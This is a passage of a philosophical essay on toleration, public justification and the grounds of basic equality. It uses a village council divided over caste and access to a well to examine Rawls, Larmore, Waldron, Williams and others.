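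Rawls therefore allows tolerant citizens to restrict the sect only when they sincerely and reasonably believe that their own security and the institutions of liberty are in danger. Otherwise they should leave it alone and hope that its members come to value their freedom. On this account, equal liberty and evidence of a threat together justify protecting the procedure, but dislike of the sect's teachings does not.

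Germany's Constitutional Court reasoned in a similar way in 2017, when it refused to ban the National Democratic Party. The court found that the party's ethnic idea of the nation violated human dignity and that the party aimed to overthrow the democratic order. But it saw no sign that the party was strong enough to succeed. McKinnon (2013), in *Vertical Toleration as a Liberal Ideal*, argues that a Rawlsian state should go further and sometimes tolerate certain kinds of citizens even when they threaten its stability.

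If a society waits to act until the sect poses a real danger, the people whom the sect wants to subordinate bear the risk that it will wait too long. Once the sect has a majority, it may be too late to act. Entrenched rights help because they protect equal votes without anyone having to decide in advance which citizens are dangerous.

### Filtering persons and filtering views

A council that wants to keep the −2 out of its decision could refuse to count that view, or it could refuse to count the people who hold it. The territory of Idaho took the second approach in 1885, when it required voters to swear that they did not belong to any organisation that taught polygamy. This disenfranchised Mormons whether or not they had more than one wife, so they lost their say over roads and taxes because of what their church taught about marriage. The Supreme Court upheld the law in *Davis v. Beason*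 (1890).

Filtering views is much less drastic. If the council strikes out the −2, each of the 60 keeps his −1 for the queue and his full weight in every other decision, and loses only the power to reduce someone else's weight.

Dworkin's argument permits only this kind of filter. The Nazi's preferences about his own life still count for as much as anyone's, since counting him for less would repeat his mistake. Harsanyi comes closer to filtering persons because he excludes part of someone's personality from the moral community, but in practice he too removes preferences and keeps the person. Hart would count every person and every view, but would not let any count override certain liberties. Rawls allows citizens to restrict what intolerant people may do, but only in self-defence.

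Larmore's filter applies when people justify basic principles, before anyone votes. It sets aside claims to natural superiority, but the state still owes a justification to the people who make them, unless rejecting equal respect puts them outside the constituency. His account therefore lets the 60 bring their views about rank to an ordinary vote, provided the constitution already secures whatever equal respect requires for the 40.

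## If some people reject equal standing, does the argument defeat itself?

The village council can refuse to count the view that low-born people should not use the well, because that view contradicts the premise of equal standing. But many of the 60 villagers who hold that view also reject the premise, and the council will make them obey rules that depend on it. If respect forbids coercing people on grounds they cannot accept, it seems to forbid the council from enforcing these rules on them.

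### The objection

1. The moral premises of a procedure must be acceptable to all reasonable people subject to it.
2. Some reasonable people reject equal standing.
3. A procedure based on equal standing therefore fails the test.

On Larmore's account, respect for persons is the reason for requiring acceptability. If some people reject equal standing, the requirement rules out the principle that justifies it, which is why critics call the position self-defeating. If the requirement rested on some unrelated principle, the argument would show only that the requirement and respect for persons conflict.

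In *Against Public Reason's Alleged Self-Defeat*, Bespalov (2021) traces one version of this objection to the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Raz wrote in 1998 that people in liberal societies disagree so deeply that it is "safe to assume" no argument will be acceptable to all of them. If he is right, an argument for equal respect won't be acceptable to all of them either.

Steven Wall's "Is Public Justification Self-Defeating?" (2002) challenges anyone who hopes to find a shared ideal behind the requirement. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on public reason explains, an ideal detailed enough to imply the requirement is likely to be one that reasonable people dispute, while an ideal vague enough for everyone to share may not imply it. For example, nearly everyone in the village could agree that neighbours should treat one another decently. But an elder among the 60, who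 gives the 40 food in bad years, thinks he already does this and sees nothing indecent in keeping them from the well.

*Self-defeat and the foundations of public reason* (Bajaj, 2017) reports David Enoch's 2013 suggestion that the requirement of acceptability may undermine itself. Enoch compares it to the theory "Controversy undermines the goodness of any theory." People dispute that theory, so by its own standard it is not a good one.

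People can reject the requirement without rejecting equality, because they may disagree, in Nagel's words, about "what kind of equal respect or consideration we owe each other". According to the political philosopher Franz Mang, for example, Raz and Wall generally endorse tolerance and mutual respect but understand these values differently from the philosophers they criticise. The elder disagrees more fundamentally, because he denies that he owes the 40 equal respect of any kind. A reply that appeals to shared liberal values might persuade Raz, but it gives the elder no reason to accept the requirement.

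Step 2 is also ambiguous. Bespalov distinguishes the claim that some people reject a justification from the claim that we could not reasonably expect them to accept it. The elder might reject equal standing out of stubbornness even though the scriptures he trusts teach it. In that case the council could justify equal standing to him even though he rejects it. The objection works only if some people would still find no reason to accept the premise after thinking carefully from their own starting points. Bespalov's examples include believers who hold that the pious deserve more respect than the blasphemous.

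### What Larmore concedes

Larmore accepts the second step. He says in his 1999 paper that people can reason in good faith without arriving at respect for persons, so the moral basis of liberal democracy can appeal only to those who happen to be committed to it. He thinks liberals can easily forget this because the commitment is so familiar that they don't notice it.

In a footnote, Larmore also agrees with Stanley Fish, a literary scholar and critic of liberalism, that liberalism has to exclude some people, as every political doctrine does. He cites Fish's "Mission Impossible" (1997), an essay on the boundary between church and state. Larmore's only reservation is that political liberalism stands out for how many people it includes.

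These concessions weaken one charge against Larmore. Cyrenne (2004), in *Should Political Liberals Uphold Universal Values?*, finds a "deep and irresolvable contradiction" in political liberalism. Larmore starts from the observation that the more people discuss the most important questions, the more they disagree, yet he ends with a core morality that all citizens can come to affirm. There is no contradiction if Larmore does not expect every reasonable citizen to affirm it, and in 1999 he plainly does not. But Cyrenne's complaint also raises the harder question of why, if disagreement is enough to keep a religious doctrine out of a city's charter, it is not enough to keep out equal respect.

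The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* describes a dilemma in which the principle of public justification either applies to itself and fails, or escapes only because its defenders make an arbitrary exception for it. Larmore's account gives a reason for the exception. Respect for persons explains why a city's majority should care about religious disagreement at all. If liberals dropped respect because people dispute it, they would no longer have a reason to drop anything else on that ground, and the clause that makes everyone pay for the majority church's schools could go back into the charter. Larmore can therefore consistently treat respect differently from a creed, though this does not show that he is right about respect.

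Cyrenne would avoid the problem by judging institutions by their effects on people's lives, because he expects more agreement about those effects than about principles. He may be right about drains and hospitals. But the villagers already agree that if the well were opened, the 40 would walk less and the 60 would share water with people they consider beneath them. They disagree about how much each of these effects matters.

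### What the remedy offers a dissenter

Larmore's remedy is to ask what citizens would accept if they were reasonable and also committed to equal respect. The elder's rejection of equal standing therefore does not count against a principle.

Suppose the elder asks why he must share the well. The council can tell him that if he respected his neighbours as equals, he would see a reason to share it. He can reply that if the council believed in ritual purity, it would see a reason to keep them away. Both statements may be true, but neither gives the other side a reason to change its position.

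Van Schoelandt (2014), in *Justification, coercion, and the place of public reason*, compares Larmore's move with one that Wall describes, which credits a person with full awareness of every relevant consideration. Any sound argument would then count as a justification to that person, even one he could never follow. Larmore instead adds a single commitment and otherwise works from what the person already believes. The elder keeps his gods, his diet and his views about marriage, and the council must justify its basic rules without asking him to give these up. A state that imposed the whole truth as it saw it would not offer him this protection.

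On the well itself, however, the council cannot justify the rule to the elder as he is. Under Larmore's own formula, the rule should be as justifiable to him as to the council. It would be more honest for the council to admit that it cannot meet this standard than to say it has justified the rule to an imaginary version of him.

Yet giving in to the elder would not solve the council's problem, because closing the well would coerce the 40 on grounds that they cannot accept. No rule about the well meets Larmore's formula for both the elder and the people he wants to exclude, so the council has to decide whose objection to set aside. Larmore sets aside the elder's, because the elder denies others the claim that he would be making for himself. This choice is defensible, but it relies on equality. The requirement of acceptability cannot justify it alone, since each side can invoke that requirement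 against the other.

### Who counts as reasonable?

Other political liberals respond by narrowing the constituency, the set of people to whom a principle must be justifiable. Almost all of them narrow it to some extent. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, nobody thinks that a law against murder must be acceptable to people who sincerely want to kill, and sexists' rejection of a law against discrimination does not seem to count against that law.

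Rawls counts citizens as reasonable only if they are committed to fair terms of cooperation and recognise what he calls the burdens of judgment. These are the ordinary causes of honest disagreement, such as conflicting evidence, vague concepts and different experiences of life. If the elder will not cooperate with the 40 on fair terms as equals, he fails the first condition, and step 2 is false in Rawls's sense of "reasonable".

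This makes the objection easy to answer, but the answer less informative. If people who reject equality are unreasonable by definition, the fact that all reasonable people accept it tells us little about equality. The elder may weigh evidence as carefully as anyone and admit that honest people disagree with him, yet still count as unreasonable. But "unreasonable" is a technical term here, and the people it describes keep their legal and political rights. The elder would still have his vote, but he could no longer defeat a principle by rejecting it.

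Bespalov describes how Estlund makes the circularity explicit. If a principle requires acceptance only by a qualified group, it needs only that group's acceptance to pass its own test. This is coherent, but a great many principles could pass such a test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates Estlund's point with the principle that moral rules are valid only when Albert endorses them. If Albert endorses this principle too, it satisfies itself.

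In the village, either side can easily achieve this kind of success by choosing who is qualified to judge basic principles. If the council says that only people who accept equal standing are qualified, the 40 qualify and all of them accept its premise. The elder can get the same unanimity from the 60 by saying that only people who accept rank by birth are qualified.

Estlund rightly concludes that political liberals must claim that their basic principle is true, not only that qualified people accept it. This is a large concession for Rawls, who wanted political philosophy to do without claims to truth. It is a much smaller one for Larmore, since he already thinks that respect binds people whether or not they accept it.

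Jonathan Quong avoids the problem by changing the theory's aim. In *Liberalism without Perfection* (2010), he aims to show that liberal ideals fit together among citizens who already hold abstract values of freedom, equality and fairness but disagree about religion and the good life, not to convert non-liberals. Even holding these abstract values may not be enough, because people can weigh them against other things. Quong imagines a woman, Anna, who accepts them but on balance opposes laws against employment discrimination for religious reasons. He therefore expects citizens to give the liberal values priority on questions of justice.

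Bajaj objects that people can weigh freedom, equality and fairness in plausible ways and still reject the requirement of public justification. Excluding them makes Quong's theory coherent, but it also leaves out some of the disagreement the theory was supposed to handle. The theory has a more basic limit for the elder, because Quong can explain to egalitarians why their practice of setting religion aside makes sense, but he has no answer for someone who asks why they should be an egalitarian.

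Andrew Lister chooses the constituency differently. He thinks public justification makes a kind of civic friendship possible between people who disagree deeply, and that he has no reason to care whether his principles are acceptable to people who do not want this relationship. Bespalov replies that someone who accepts the duty to justify laws to his fellow citizens still has that duty when some of them do not care about friendship, and could look for other values that might persuade them. Civic friendship would also be an odd test in the village, since the elder's refusal to treat the 40 as fellow citizens is what makes a justification urgent.

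### Must the principle pass its own test?

Bajaj thinks that defenders of public justification have misunderstood its role. The principle sets out when a state may legitimately impose political rules. As Bespalov explains the argument, the principle is not itself a rule that a state imposes, so it does not have to satisfy the condition it sets for such rules. Similarly, a building code's requirement that every house have a fire exit does not apply to the code itself, because the code is not a house.

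Wall replies that there is no "clean separation" between defending a test of public justification and publicly justifying a political arrangement, because showing that an arrangement is justified includes explaining what justifies it. If the council tells the elder that the well rule is legitimate because it passes the test, the test becomes one of the council's reasons. Bajaj denies that the principle must be part of the case for each rule. On his view, the council could defend the rule by pointing to the long walk for water, without mentioning the principle.

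Bespalov's complaint is practical: if the principle can never become law without defeating itself, ignoring it will always be legal, and its supporters will have to fight for it again after every election. This is somewhat unfair, because a constitution can protect particular rights, such as freedom of worship, without containing a general theory of legitimacy. But Bajaj's defence works much better for the principle of public justification than for equal standing. The state imposes the rule "one adult, one vote", which puts equal standing directly into the procedure. The elder can fairly ask for a justification of that rule even if nobody mentions the principle behind it.

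Kevin Vallier argues in "Public Reason Is Not Self-Defeating" (2016) that self-defeat would be a serious problem only if people's rejection of the principle left some critically important law without a justification. He expects this to be rare, since people usually have many reasons for supporting such laws and most have never heard of the principle. He is probably right about laws against theft, but the laws most important to the 40 are the ones that give them equal votes and equal access to the well, and those are the laws the elder is most likely to have no reason to accept.

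Bespalov argues that the principle can pass its own test if its defenders stop basing it on equal respect. He cites Patriarch Kirill, the head of the Russian Orthodox Church, who in 2016 called it a heresy to place human rights above God's word. An argument from the dignity of conscience is unlikely to persuade Kirill that the state should have no official church, but an argument that social peace requires this might.

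Bespalov begins his own argument by separating law from morality. Someone can accept a legal principle while rejecting it as a moral one. For example, many people think it morally right to punch someone who insults them but also think the law should forbid brawling. Bespalov then distinguishes two ways of doing politics. Competitors try to win support for their values without forcing them on others, while combatants use the state to impose their morality, which he describes as treating politics as war. If competitors exclude combatants from the legitimate political process, the combatants cannot complain, because they could have expected this treatment, just as a footballer who keeps kicking his opponents can expect to be sent off.

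This argument confuses two kinds of expectation. The elder can predict that the council will overrule him, but it does not follow that he has a reason to accept its grounds for doing so. Bespalov admits that combatants need not agree that their exclusion is morally right, but the objection requires some such agreement. A village that lived by caste could use the same argument. Everyone there knows the rules, so a low-born man who goes to the well can expect a beating, but this does not justify the beating. Peace is a better reason than prediction, but if the 60 are strong enough to cause trouble, the easiest way to keep the peace may be to close the well.

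### Coercing the dissenter anyway

Van Schoelandt opens his paper with a remark by Burton Dreben, a philosopher who was close to Rawls. Asked what he would say to an Adolf Hitler, Dreben replied that there was nothing to say: "You shoot him." Most people would agree that a state may use force against a tyrant, or against a man who attacks his neighbours because he thinks them inferior, even if it cannot justify this to him. But political liberals seem to have said that a state may not use force against people if it cannot justify this to them.

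Van Schoelandt distinguishes impersonal from interpersonal justification. An impersonal justification gives good reasons for coercing someone, while an interpersonal one gives reasons that the person can appreciate from his own perspective. The council has a good impersonal justification for opening the well, since the 40 need water and the 60 lose little by sharing it, but it lacks an interpersonal justification to offer the elder.

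Quong says that we may coerce a deeply illiberal man called Carl by appealing to values that everyone ought to endorse. If Carl cannot see the force of our reasons, "that is not a defect in our justifications, but rather a defect in Carl." Van Schoelandt thinks that this gives up the distinctive idea of public reason, because a perfectionist who wants to promote the true religion could say the same about anyone who fails to see its truth. Political liberals must therefore either deny that the state may protect basic freedoms against people like Carl or admit that some coercion needs no interpersonal justification.

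Van Schoelandt chooses the second option. In his view, interpersonal justification is part of what makes a group the kind of moral community whose members can make moral demands on each other with authority. It is not a condition for permissible coercion, so the council may stop the elder from blocking the well even if it cannot justify this to him. But the council would be wrong to assume that its demand already has authority for him as a member of that community.

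This seems to describe the elder's case better than any attempt to show that he has been given a reason after all. But it removes the step in Larmore's argument that says coercion needs a justification acceptable to each person. If the council may coerce the elder without one, the father who objects to paying for another church's schools can ask why the city may not coerce him too. Van Schoelandt would rely on established rights and norms against interference. A defender of Larmore could say instead that the city may coerce someone without such a justification only to protect people's equal standing. That would protect the father, but the argument would again depend on equality.

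### Could a defender of caste argue the same way?

Larmore holds that the authority of respect for persons does not depend on people's agreement. Suppose a Brahmin jurist says the same about rank by birth, because he thinks rank is the source of all legitimate law. He tests a law by asking what people would accept if they reasoned in good faith and accepted their rank. If low-born villagers object to the law, he replies that their objection assumes they are equals and so does not refute it. Larmore's account contains a counterpart to each of these moves, so the moves alone cannot favour equality.

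Nagel raised a similar question when he asked how liberals are less partial than someone who imposes a state religion, if they enforce institutions that meet their own standard of impartiality and not everyone accepts that standard. He begins his reply by saying that any interpretation of impartiality will be controversial, but "at a different level" from disputes about the good life. This helps with the city's church, because a creed is about how to live, while equal respect is about how to treat people who live differently. It helps much less with caste, because the claim that a Brahmin counts for more than a Shudra is also about how much weight to give people, so it competes with equal respect at the same level.

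An obvious difference is that equality may be true and caste false. Van Schoelandt reports that Enoch insists that when someone coerces others on moral grounds, his reason is that his view is true, not that he believes it. This makes the symmetry seem weaker. An innocent defendant and a guilty one may both say "I didn't do it," but using the same words does not make their positions equal. If the 40 matter as much as the 60, the council has a good reason for its rule and the jurist has none for his. But this cannot settle the argument between them, since each claims to be the innocent defendant, so they will have to produce evidence or reasons.

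Wider acceptance is a weaker reason to prefer equality. Larmore is right that respect for persons fits into many ways of life, and a premise with broad support leaves fewer people living under a principle they reject. But in the village, 60 out of 100 people support rank. Larmore cannot count that in rank's favour, because he denies that respect gets its authority from being popular. The jurist could also ask why anyone should count supporters at all, since counting each supporter once already assumes that a Shudra's agreement is worth as much as a Brahmin's.

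A more important difference is what each premise offers the people who lose by it. The council asks the elder to accept the same standing as everyone else, while the jurist asks the low-born villager to accept a lower standing than the jurist's own. The council can tell the elder that it would grant him, on the same terms, any authority over its members that it claims over him. The jurist can offer the villager nothing equivalent, except perhaps a higher birth in the next life, which means nothing to a villager who doesn't believe in rebirth.

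The argument will not persuade a strict believer in rank, because he does not think he owes a low-born villager a justification that the villager could accept. But many defenders of hierarchy are less strict. Some evangelical Christians and Confucians, for example, accept that everyone has an equal claim to a justification and deny only equal roles or an equal say. They still have to justify the hierarchy to the people at the bottom. Whether the villager could accept the justification also matters to people who are undecided and can imagine themselves in either position.

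The jurist also faces a problem if he raises the self-defeat objection himself. If the council wrongs him by imposing a premise he cannot accept, then his own rule also wrongs the 40. Rawls made the same point about intolerant sects that demand toleration. The jurist may still use the objection to argue that egalitarians cannot hold all their principles at once, since anyone may adopt an opponent's assumptions for the sake of argument. But even if he succeeds, he will not have given anyone a reason to believe in caste.

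### Contested and unjustified

A claim is contested if people dispute it, and unjustified if there are not good enough reasons for it. Aristotle disagreed with the Greeks who thought slavery rested only on convention and force, but his disagreement did not weaken their case.

The conclusion of the three-step objection is that a procedure based on equal standing fails a test of acceptability. To show that equal standing is unjustified, the objection would need another premise, that a moral claim is justified only if all reasonable people can accept it. But reasonable people dispute that premise too, so it would be unjustified by its own standard, like the theory about controversy in Enoch's example. The premise would also count against rank by birth, which the 40 dispute, and against nearly every other moral view with any content.

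Someone who finds the objection convincing can keep equal standing and give up the first step. Many of the critics do something close to this. Raz and Wall accept that people deserve mutual respect but doubt that respect requires every coercive principle to be acceptable to everyone. If they are right, Larmore's derivation of neutral justification is undermined, because it depends on that requirement. A council could still give each person one vote on the ground that they are equals.

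The objection does defeat any claim that a value aggregation procedure can be neutral in every respect. If a council told the 60 villagers that its procedure took no side in their moral disagreements, that would be false, because the procedure sides with the 40 on whether they are equals. The reply to the regress of procedures doesn't depend on complete neutrality, but it does need a premise that people with very different moral outlooks can accept. That premise has to be corrected, because although many such people can accept equal standing, some sincere and reasonable people cannot. The council can tell the elder that it is taking sides against him on this point, but it still needs to give reasons for thinking that its side is right.

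## What reasons can be given to someone who rejects equal standing?

The council has told the village elder that he and the 40 low-born villagers are equals, and he reasonably asks in what respect. Some of the 40 are cleverer than he is, some are less clever, a few are kinder than anyone else in the village, and one or two steal. Whatever quality the council names, people will have it in different amounts, so he asks why their standing shouldn't vary too.

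Philosophers who believe in equality also find it hard to justify. Arneson (1999), in *What, If Anything, Renders All Humans Morally Equal?*, calls this the Singer Problem, after Peter Singer. Many people think that humans matter more than dogs because humans can reason and plan their lives. But these abilities come in degrees. If having them makes humans matter more than dogs, it seems that having more of them should make some humans matter more than others. Singer avoids the problem by giving equal weight to equal interests, so that a rat's toothache counts for as much as an equally painful one in a child. Arneson points out that this may still rank some humans above others, because a creative genius could have richer interests than an ordinary person, much as an ordinary person has richer interests than a baboon.

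The council could avoid appealing to any shared quality and promise only to treat people alike unless it has a compelling reason not to. The elder can agree to that, since he thinks low birth is a compelling reason. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) rejects this purely procedural idea of equality partly because slave and caste systems could satisfy it.

### Points inside a circle

Rawls's own answer uses a comparison from geometry. A point (x, y) lies inside a circle of radius 1 centred at (0, 0) if x² + y² is less than 1. The centre lies inside, and so does the point (0.9, 0), because 0.81 is less than 1. The second point is much nearer the edge, but both are equally inside the circle. Rawls calls being inside the circle a range property, meaning that things can have it equally while differing in the quantities it depends on.

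For people, the relevant range property is moral personality, which means having the capacities for a conception of one's own good and for a sense of justice, each to some minimum degree. Everyone who meets this minimum has a claim to equal justice. Someone with an unusually fine sense of fairness might make a good judge and earn the benefits of the office, but she gets no extra basic rights. Children qualify because they have the potential to develop these capacities, and Rawls holds that no race or recognised group lacks moral personality.

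The elder already accepts part of this. He blames the 40 when they break a promise or take water at night, and blame makes sense only if they can tell right from wrong. The Manusmriti makes a similar assumption when it promises an obedient Shudra a higher birth. So he can hardly deny that his neighbours have a sense of justice, but he can deny that having one settles their rank. Rawls does not prove that it does. He says of his account that "none of this is literally argument" and presents it as the natural completion of his theory, which the elder does not hold.

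Arneson objects that a range property needs a justification. Suppose someone claims that being tall gives people moral status and that everyone over six feet is a first-class citizen. If height matters, why doesn't a man of six foot five outrank a man who only just qualifies? Arneson sees the same gap in Rawls, since nobody has explained where the minimum for a sense of justice lies or why differences above it should not count.

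Where the minimum lies matters a great deal for infants, people with advanced dementia and clever animals, but it hardly matters in the village, because 40 adults who farm, marry and argue about the law are well above any plausible minimum. The elder would do better to argue from the differences among people above it.

In *Arbitrariness and the Threshold for Moral Status*, Floris and Timmer (2025) separate these two complaints and focus on where the line is placed. They argue that thresholds for moral status are arbitrary, and not only vague as the usual defence claims. On their account, a vague line leaves some cases without a definite answer, whereas an arbitrary line is one that nobody has sufficient reason to draw in one place rather than another. They would keep the thresholds but let crossing one make only a moderate difference. They conclude that nobody can consistently hold both that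 persons are equals and that persons rank far above other animals, and they give up the ranking. Most people would find that a large concession, but it does not help answer the elder.

According to the abstract of a talk at the AAP Conference (2026), the annual meeting of the Australasian Association of Philosophy, existing accounts cannot explain why the threshold matters, so they end up making status proportional to capacity. The speaker also argued that a hierarchy of merit is more attractive than egalitarians admit. That may be so, but such a hierarchy would put the most able of the 40 above the least able of the 60, which the elder's ranking rules out.

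A simpler basis for equal standing would be a quality that people either have or lack entirely. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed that persons differ from other creatures in wanting some of their desires, and not others, to move them to act, as a smoker may want not to act on his craving. Arneson imagines a deer that, when in heat, feels a passing revulsion at its usual desire to graze. The deer would have Frankfurt's quality, but it is hard to believe that this would make it a person. The quality doesn't come in degrees, but it seems too slight to support equal rights.

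### Declining to look

Ian Carter tries to supply the missing reason in "Respect and the Basis of Equality" (2011). He argues that respecting people involves treating them as opaque, which he calls opacity respect. Once we know that someone is above the minimum, we don't measure how well she reasons or controls herself, because doing so would offend her dignity. An electoral officer shows opacity respect when he checks that a voter is an adult but doesn't ask whether she understands the budget. Carter is chiefly concerned with how a state should treat its citizens, since doctors and teachers often have to assess these abilities.

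In *Basic Equality Revisited*, Carter (2021) answers critics who think the range property only hides real differences. Without denying those differences, he argues that societies construct people's moral and political status, and that they ought to base it on the range property rather than on the varying capacities underneath.

Carter's appeal to opacity is a good reply to Mill, whose examinations would have measured voters' minds. It is less effective against caste, which doesn't measure minds either, so the elder could say that he too declines to inspect his neighbours' abilities. Carter can answer that the elder bases status on birth, which has nothing to do with the range property. But the elder never agreed that status should depend on the range property alone, and he can accept opacity without agreeing to that.

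Waldron, in *One Another's Equals* (2017), denies that equality rests on any single characteristic. NYU Law's *What Makes Us Equal?* recounts that the book grew out of lectures that began with Hastings Rashdall's theory of human inequality. Rashdall, an Oxford philosopher and clergyman, thought it could be right to sacrifice the well-being of very many Chinese and black people to make a higher life possible for a smaller number of whites. Waldron opposes this by appealing to a set of overlapping range properties, which include reason, moral thought, and the capacities to lead a life of one's own and to love.

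The reviewer for Standpoint complained that Waldron exposes the weakness of each capacity and then adopts them all as a cluster. But the cluster makes a precise ranking of people hard to defend, because anyone who ranks them by their capacities has to say how much a greater capacity for love makes up for a weaker capacity for logic, and there is no agreed scale for this. That does not show that no ranking is correct.

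Waldron also takes religious grounds seriously. In an earlier book, *God, Locke, and Equality* (2002), he explained how John Locke's theology gives a reason for putting the threshold where it is. Locke thought that anyone able to form abstract ideas can work out that God exists and made people for his own purposes. On this view, everyone who can do this answers to God equally directly, however clever they are. According to Commonweal, Waldron does not think equality requires a transcendent feature that everyone has in exactly the same way, such as being made in God's image, but he acknowledges that relying on a range of capacities makes it hard to include profoundly disabled people.

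A Christian who reserves the priesthood for men can accept Locke's premises, and so can a Muslim who thinks a wife should obey her husband. The elder believes his creator ranked people from the start. A religious reason can be decisive for people who share the theology, but the council could not base its procedure on one without doing what Larmore forbids.

### Are the sceptics on the elder's side?

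Some philosophers think people are not equals. UWM's *Are we truly equal?* describes the view of Stan Husi, who says he would always save Gandhi rather than Hitler from a sinking ship. Husi argues that if many things affect how much a person matters, and people differ in all of them, it is extremely improbable that everyone's total would be the same.

Steinhoff attacks the idea of equal respect and concern in *Do All Persons Have Equal Moral Worth?*, a collection he edited. He thinks that Albert Schweitzer, who ran a hospital in Gabon, had more moral worth than others. The book's publisher notes that egalitarians often say such views do not deserve to be taken seriously, but this does not answer them.

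Arneson's distinction between earned and unearned worth deals with part of this. Like Darwall's distinction between esteem and recognition, it lets an egalitarian admire Gandhi and not Hitler without giving them different basic claims. The argument from improbability remains. It works if basic standing is a total of many separate amounts, but not if standing is a range property, since it is no coincidence that all the points inside a circle are equally inside it. But then Arneson's question about why the range matters still needs an answer.

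The sceptics have shown that equality is harder to justify than most people assume, but not that anyone should rank people by birth. If worth depends on what people are like and how they live, it will vary within every caste, and a kind water-carrier will outrank a cruel priest. Husi does not believe that nature or any cosmic order divides people into ranks.

In *Basic Equality*, Sagar (2024) accepts that there seem to be no good arguments for the truth of basic equality, so he gives up the search for an independent foundation. He treats the commitment as something that grew out of people's practice of treating one another as equals. For much of Western history, he says, inequality was the default, and equality became the dominant view in less than a century. The commitment is roughly like the value of a ten-pound note, which people are not mistaken to accept even though nothing in the paper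 it is printed on explains its worth.

This should reassure people who already treat others as equals and worry that they cannot prove they are right. For the elder, it is an invitation to join a practice when he already has an older one. However, if he is an Indian citizen, he has lived all his adult life under a constitution that gives his vote and his neighbour's equal value, and he may well be proud of it. The council can ask him why he treats the 40 as equals at the polling station but not at the well. He might answer that the state gave him no choice about treating them as equals when they vote.

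### What hierarchy says for itself

The council can examine the elder's own premises instead of offering him new ones. Bernard Williams, in "The Idea of Equality" (1962), observed that people who mistreat others because of their colour rarely give colour as the whole reason. They say that the others are less intelligent or less responsible. They thereby accept that they need a relevant reason, and other people can check whether the one they give is true. Aristotle's defence of slavery likewise depends on a claim about who can deliberate.

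If the elder appeals to birth alone, the council can ask what birth has to do with thirst. A theologically minded elder can answer that people earn their birth by what they did in earlier lives. But the elder is then treating rank as earned, and assuming that the same moral law applies to high-born and low-born souls. The elder is also accusing the 40 of offences that nobody can specify, on the word of people who benefit if the 40 are found guilty.

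Defenders of hierarchy often add that the people at the bottom accept it. Williams tests such claims with what he calls the critical theory principle, in an essay in *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005). Under this principle, people's acceptance of a justification does not count if it was produced by the power that the justification is supposed to support. Suppose the village priests taught the 40 as children that they deserved their place, kept them out of school, and had them beaten if they asked why. If the 40 later say that the well is rightly closed to them, their agreement is evidence that the teaching worked and does not help to justify closing the well.

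Williams developed the test in *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), where he asks whether people would still hold a belief if they understood how they had come to hold it. The question is hypothetical, but history sometimes provides evidence. In 1956, several hundred thousand Dalits followed Ambedkar in leaving Hinduism for Buddhism, which suggests that any acceptance they had shown before was not very firm.

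A belief fails the test if it depends on people not seeing how they acquired it. Being taught at school is not enough to make a belief fail, since most true beliefs would then fail too. Egalitarian states also teach children equality, but pupils can learn that a democratic government put it in the curriculum, and why, without losing their reason to believe in it. A low-born villager who learns that the priests taught him to accept his rank in order to keep their own does lose a reason to accept it, because he had relied on them as honest interpreters of the scriptures. But a devout villager might learn this and still believe, and Williams would then have to let his acceptance count.

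The test also doesn't refute the elder's own conviction. It removes evidence he might use, which matters to him only if he cares whether the 40 accept their place. Williams thought a ruler who claims authority over people, and doesn't merely overpower them, has to care. The Spartans made no such claim over their serfs, the helots, whom they treated as a conquered enemy. The elder does claim that the 40 have a duty to obey, so he has something to justify to them. A strict believer in rank will again deny that he owes them any justification.

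### Reform from within

Believers can also find reasons for equality in their own tradition. The Bhagavad Gita, which many Hindus revere more than any law code, teaches that the wise look with an equal eye on a learned Brahmin, a cow, an elephant, a dog and an outcaste. The council could ask the elder how he reconciles this with his position on the well. He could reply that the list puts the outcaste next to the dog, and that the same poem gives the four varnas different duties. Ambedkar doubted that such readings could reform caste while the law books kept their authority.

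An-Na'im appeals to the authority of the Qur'an to argue that Islamic law should give equal rights to women and non-Muslims. He uses a method developed by his teacher, the Sudanese thinker Mahmoud Mohamed Taha, who distinguished the verses Muhammad received in Mecca from those he received later, when he governed Medina. Taha held that the earlier verses address all human beings as free and equal, while many of the later ones suited the conditions of a seventh-century state. Classical jurists had generally let later verses override earlier ones where they conflicted. Taha proposed reversing this order because conditions had changed. An-Na'im adds a principle of reciprocity, that people should grant others what they would claim for themselves. He thinks all the major cultural traditions contain this principle, though they have usually applied it only to their own members.

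Taha's argument gives a Muslim reasons for equal standing that start from the Qur'an, which neither Rawls nor Carter can offer. But those reasons depend on a new theory of how to read revelation, which most jurists do not accept. The Sudanese government hanged Taha for apostasy in 1985. Even if a tradition can be read as egalitarian, a believer still has to decide whether that is the best reading.

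In *Islam and Liberal Citizenship* (2009), Andrew March looks for reasons that orthodox Muslims could accept for being loyal citizens of a non-Muslim liberal state, drawing on jurists whose authority they already recognise. One reason comes from the classical law of safe conduct. A Muslim who lives under a non-Muslim ruler's guarantee of security has made an agreement and must not betray it. Other arguments rest on Qur'an 60:8, which permits Muslims to deal kindly and justly with non-Muslims who have not fought them over religion.

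March's arguments should persuade more believers than An-Na'im's do, because they leave orthodox doctrine largely as it is. But they also establish less, because he writes about Muslims who live as a minority. A duty to keep faith with a state that protects you does not determine what you should grant a minority when your own group makes the laws.

Charles Taylor, a Canadian philosopher, generalises this approach in "Conditions of an Unforced Consensus on Human Rights" (1999). He separates norms of conduct from the beliefs that justify them, and suggests that different traditions could agree on the norms while each keeps its own justification. For example, reforming Buddhists in Thailand supported democracy and human rights because they believed in non-violence and in each person's responsibility for their own enlightenment, and did not need the Western idea of a person as the bearer of rights.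 Taylor calls such a consensus unforced because each side reaches it from its own convictions. He hopes the parties will later come to understand one another's reasons.

This works best for norms such as a ban on torture. Taylor recognises that equality between the sexes is harder, because people may have built their identities on the difference between men and women. A man may have to change most of his habits to accept his wife as an equal, but not to give up torture.

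### The Universal Declaration as a test case

The United Nations tried something like Taylor's method in 1948. Article 1 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights states that all human beings are born free and equal in dignity and rights. Article 21 calls for elections by universal and equal suffrage, so on paper the agreement included an equal say.

The drafters of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights deliberately left out the grounds for equal standing. Brazil wanted Article 1 to say that God created human beings in his image. P. C. Chang, the Chinese delegate, objected that many people did not share that belief. The drafters left out God and also deleted a statement that people's reason and conscience came from nature. Hansa Mehta of India persuaded her colleagues to write "all human beings" where an earlier draft had "all men".

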